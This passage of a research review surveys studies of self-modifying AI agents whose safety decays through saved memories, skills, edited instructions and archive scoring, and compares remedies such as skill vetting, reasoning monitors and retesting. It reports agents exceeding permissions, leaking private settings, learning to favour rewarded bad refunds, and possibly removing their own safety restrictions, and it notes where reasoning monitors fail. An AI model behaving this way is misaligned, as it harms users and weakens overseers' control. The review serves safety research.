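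In the first result, the agent had worked on ordinary programming problems and saved advice for itself about how to solve them. It then refused about half of the harmful requests instead of nearly all of them, although its weights had not changed and nobody had deleted a safety rule. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Saved text can evidently make refusals less likely even when the safety training is intact.

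The workflow also changed for a harmless reason. A search program looked for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming problems, and selected one that wrote three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

In the second memory test, Shao and colleagues gave each agent a history in which one kind of response had earned good ratings, then a new case in which that response was wrong. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these histories to mislead the agents, so the 71.8% rate does not estimate how often this would happen in practice.

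In another experiment, an agent built up its own history over 100 rounds of simulated customer service and answered ten test questions every ten rounds. It remained safe until round 60, when its test results suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. An operator who tested the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. This was a single simulation with few test questions, but it shows how an agent can turn one rewarded mistake into a policy.

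Models that changed their weights by training on self-generated data gradually became less safe in every comparison, even when the data contained nothing harmful. One agent trained to operate a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

The tool results are harder to interpret. An agent might write a program to unpack files, for example, and later use it on a file designed to overwrite something important. But language models often write insecure code whether or not they save it for reuse, and the 65.5% has no "before" figure to compare it with.

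### Comparing an agent with an unmodified copy

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism of the misevolution study in *SEABench*. Even if an agent behaves worse after modifying itself, a particular failure could be due to chance or something else. To identify the cause, they ran each self-modifying agent alongside a copy that could not change itself.

The agent in SEABench is a personal assistant with access to the email, calendar, finances and health records of an invented user. In each of 48 sequences, it does five ordinary tasks and may edit one part of itself: its instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The researchers then switch off self-modification and give five safety tests to the agent and to a copy that did not modify itself. They attribute a failure to self-modification only if the agent fails, the copy stays safe, and a language model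 acting as judge traces the failure to something the agent saved.

Across three models and 720 tests, the agents that had modified themselves failed 316 times (43.9%) and the copies never did. The modified agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

The contrast of 316 to zero is misleading on its own, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the modified agent would fail and the copy would pass. A program rewrote each test up to five times to find such a version. Across all versions of the tests, the modified agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%). In 514 cases only the modified agent failed, and in 242 only the copy did. Self-modification therefore made failures about a third more common, and even this may be too high, since the program was rewriting the tests to make only the modified agent fail. The method also can't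 identify which edit caused a failure, because that would require a copy that differs from the agent by only that edit.

Agents that edited their tools and skills did worst, failing 55.8% of the selected tests. One of them wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, instead of by default. Agents that edited their instructions often added a rule that began with "always", which then took priority over the safety rules at the top of the same file. The safety rules were still there, word for word, but the agent no longer followed them, so a check that only looks for deleted rules would miss the failure.

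### When a malicious task comes first

The tasks in SEABench were harmless, but *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when some early tasks are malicious. In its main example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and installs the script that leaks the settings. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

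Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. The agents included Claude Code and OpenClaw, but all ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. In each of 25 episodes, an agent did 18 tasks, alternating between three malicious ones and three harmless ones. The researchers then erased everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three more harmless tasks.

All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 loaded one in the final tasks, and 15 went on to cause harm. On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%, so most of this harm started with a person asking for it.

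This supports the view that human instructions are the main danger, but it weakens the case for screening requests as the remedy. The final request came from an innocent user, so a provider that screened it would have found nothing to block. By then the harmful instruction was gone, and only the agent's own notes remained. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues examined more closely, the rate of harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after just three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% rate suggests that a few agents can turn even harmless experience into a harmful skill.

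### One permission check over several generations

A self-modifying system may not reverse an unsafe change even after someone discovers it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* that self-improving systems can keep running a faulty program long after a test has exposed it and a correct replacement exists.

The experiments used small programs that decide whether an agent may carry out a protected action, such as reading a record. In each generation, a language model proposed two new versions of the program. In most experiments, the model was told to make the program more efficient while preserving all of the permission rules. Every rewrite request included this instruction, so the model never had to remember it.

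In one example, the original program checks with the service before every action that the user still has permission. Each check uses 12 units and each action uses 1, so ten actions with their checks use 130.

During the next few generations, the model writes a new program that stores the first answer and then checks only whether the user's access token has changed, which takes 1 unit. The first action still takes 13 units, but the other nine take 2 each, for a total of 31. At this stage a user can't lose permission without a change to the token, so the new program passes every test. It replaces the original because it uses fewer units.

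After the fourth generation, the service changes. A user's permission can now depend on someone else's grant, and the user's token doesn't change when that grant ends. Because the token is unchanged, the modified program keeps acting after the permission has ended. The original program would have been safe because it checked permission every time.

The researchers then add tests for the new situation, and the program fails them. Within a few generations the model writes a correct version, which the system stores in its archive. But the system still ranks archived programs by their scores on the old tests, so the unsafe program stays at the top and the system keeps running it.

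When GPT-5.6 Sol was the editor, 22 of 24 programs became unsafe after the change. No program edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen3 Coder became unsafe, although many of Sonnet's programs failed to complete permitted work. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with parts of real self-improvement systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for managing its archive. In 22 of 48 runs, the old scores kept an unsafe program in use through 100 rounds of editing, even though the archive contained a correct one.

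To fix this, the researchers retested the stored programs with the current tests, which removed every unsafe program that those tests could detect. In new combinations of events, 3 of 48 programs still acted without permission, compared with 25 under the old scores.

Programs became unsafe even when the rules stayed the same, so the problem was not limited to changes in the service, where a human programmer could have taken the same shortcut. In one set of tasks, a program needed a user's consent before acting, but the early tests covered only half of the relevant kinds of situations. In 61 of 72 lines of descent, at least one program acted without consent. The researchers began using the full tests in the fourth generation, but after twelve generations only 33.3% of the lines had a safe program.

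Part of the reason is that each rewrite started from the current program, including its faults. When the model went back to the original program for every rewrite, 90.3% of the lines ended safely. Some systems keep the current program when both it and all the proposed replacements fail the tests. In 14 such cases, keeping the current program never restored safety, while going back to the original always did.

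In these experiments the written instruction to preserve the rules did not prevent violations, even though the model received it every time. Preventing them depended on whether the tests covered the situation and whether the system acted on the results.

### When the score includes safety

If safety decays because the score ignores it, adding safety to the score should help. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposes making each new version pass safety tests before it may produce the next one, but does not report trying this. J Rosser and Jakob Foerster tried something similar in 2025 with AgentBreeder, a system that evolves multi-agent scaffolds and can score them on safety as well as ability. When they scored both, the search found scaffolds that were safer and no less capable. It also found capable but unsafe scaffolds when they rewarded those instead. This is good evidence that misevolution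 isn't inevitable and that the choice of score matters a great deal.

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) went further and had a model improve its own safety with no outside examples or judges. The method starts with a written specification of how the model should behave. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, generates thousands of difficult situations, writes criteria for a good response to each, and checks its own work. It then responds to the situations with the specification in its context, grades the responses, and trains on the best ones.

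The training data consisted only of single questions and answers, but the model also behaved better as an agent. On a set of tests that includes the blackmail scene, its average rate of misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, its score for carrying out harmful tasks fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while its score on harmless ones stayed the same. On a test of power-seeking behaviour, the rate fell from 56.6% to 19.7%. Its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 85.2% to 82.0%.

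The result depended on what the specification contained. A version that covered only safety reduced misconduct the most but also lowered the score on harmless tasks from 76.6 to 66.8. Removing the explanations and leaving only the principles' titles made the training less effective. The researchers warn that the method would also reinforce any flawed values in the specification.

SIGMA shows that a good starting text can make a model safer when people use it to guide a controlled training process. This result is weaker evidence about agents that rewrite themselves as they work, because SIGMA changes the weights rather than the scaffold, and the model doesn't decide what to optimise. SIGMA also ran for only one round, whereas the decline that Shao and colleagues found in models training on their own data built up over many steps. Nobody has shown that SIGMA's improvement would last through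 a second round or through later training for ability. The researchers also mention that the model may have recognised some of the tests.

### What the remedies cost

Researchers have also tested remedies that let the agent modify itself but control what it keeps or does. The table compares the main remedies and shows how much self-modification each test included.

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost or remaining problem | Extent of self-modification |
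|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that its memories are only for reference (Shao and colleagues) | Working harmful code for 13.1% of requests instead of 20.6% | Still far above the original 0.6% | Three rounds |
| SafeEvolve, which checks skills before saving and reuse (Mao and colleagues) | Harm in 4.0% of final tasks instead of 21.3% | Completes 40.7% of final tasks instead of 53.3% | Six updates |
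| SafeEvolve-UP, a version that protects useful skills (Mao and colleagues) | Harm in 5.3% instead of 21.3% | Completes 52.0% instead of 53.3% | Six updates |
| Monitor the agent's reasoning (Das and colleagues) | Stops 56 of 79 harmful outputs | Also flags 11 of 113 safe ones | Five tasks |
| Run every test in each generation and return to an earlier program if necessary (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | All 288 final programs correct | The tests use up some of the savings | Twelve generations |

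The reminder about memories is easy to add, but it is still just text, and it recovered only a small part of the lost safety. A similar reminder helped more when agents were about to turn code from the internet into a tool. Without it, the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of projects that contained hidden malicious code. When the prompt told that model to refuse unsafe projects, it rejected 69.0% but still let almost a third through.

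SafeEvolve uses one model to find the dangerous parts of a new skill and another to delete or narrow them, without adding text. It also tracks which skills the agent was using when something went wrong and retires the worst. The first version often deleted steps that later tasks needed, so SafeEvolve-UP tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it. A version that judged skills only by their usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and completed 72.0% of the final tasks. Removing poor skills may therefore prevent much of the harm even without checks for danger, although those checks halve what remains.

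The reasoning monitor stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from edited instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from edited tools. When the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning can look harmless. Das and colleagues tested the monitor on a single model, Kimi K2.5, whose reasoning they could read in full. Some companies encrypt or summarise their models' reasoning, so operators using those models could not run the same check.

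Running every test in every generation gave the best results, and the final programs were still more than 43% cheaper to run than the originals, before counting the cost of testing. The savings justify that cost if a program will run many times, but testing can cost more than it saves on a short job. In the experiment where the service changed, checking programs against the current rules before use required about 23% more testing. The researchers also assume that their tests are correct. Someone can write down in advance whether a program should be allowed to read a file, but it would be much harder to write a complete set of tests for an assistant that handles a person's private life.

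A simpler precaution is to put the most important limits where the agent can't edit them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent with permission to edit its scaffold may remove the safety restrictions in it. The system it describes therefore keeps its sandboxes, network limits and scan for reward hacking in parts the agent can't modify, and a separate check rejects any edit outside the scaffold. This would have protected the sandbox setting in the Self-Taught Optimizer and the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It would not have helped with the coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests, because that agent never changed a limit. The paper also recommends that people review the evolved code before using it, but to catch such cases they would have to review saved notes and memories too.

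None of the remedies has had a long test. The longest experiment here ran for 100 rounds, and most ended within 20. Hope, the copy of Ouroboros, made more than ten times as many changes as that. The customer service agent was safe for its first 50 rounds, so a remedy that works for twelve generations could still fail later. Even after 288 correct programs, the true failure rate could be about 1%, by the earlier formula for clean records. At that rate, an operator with thousands of self-modifying agents would have dozens of unsafe ones.
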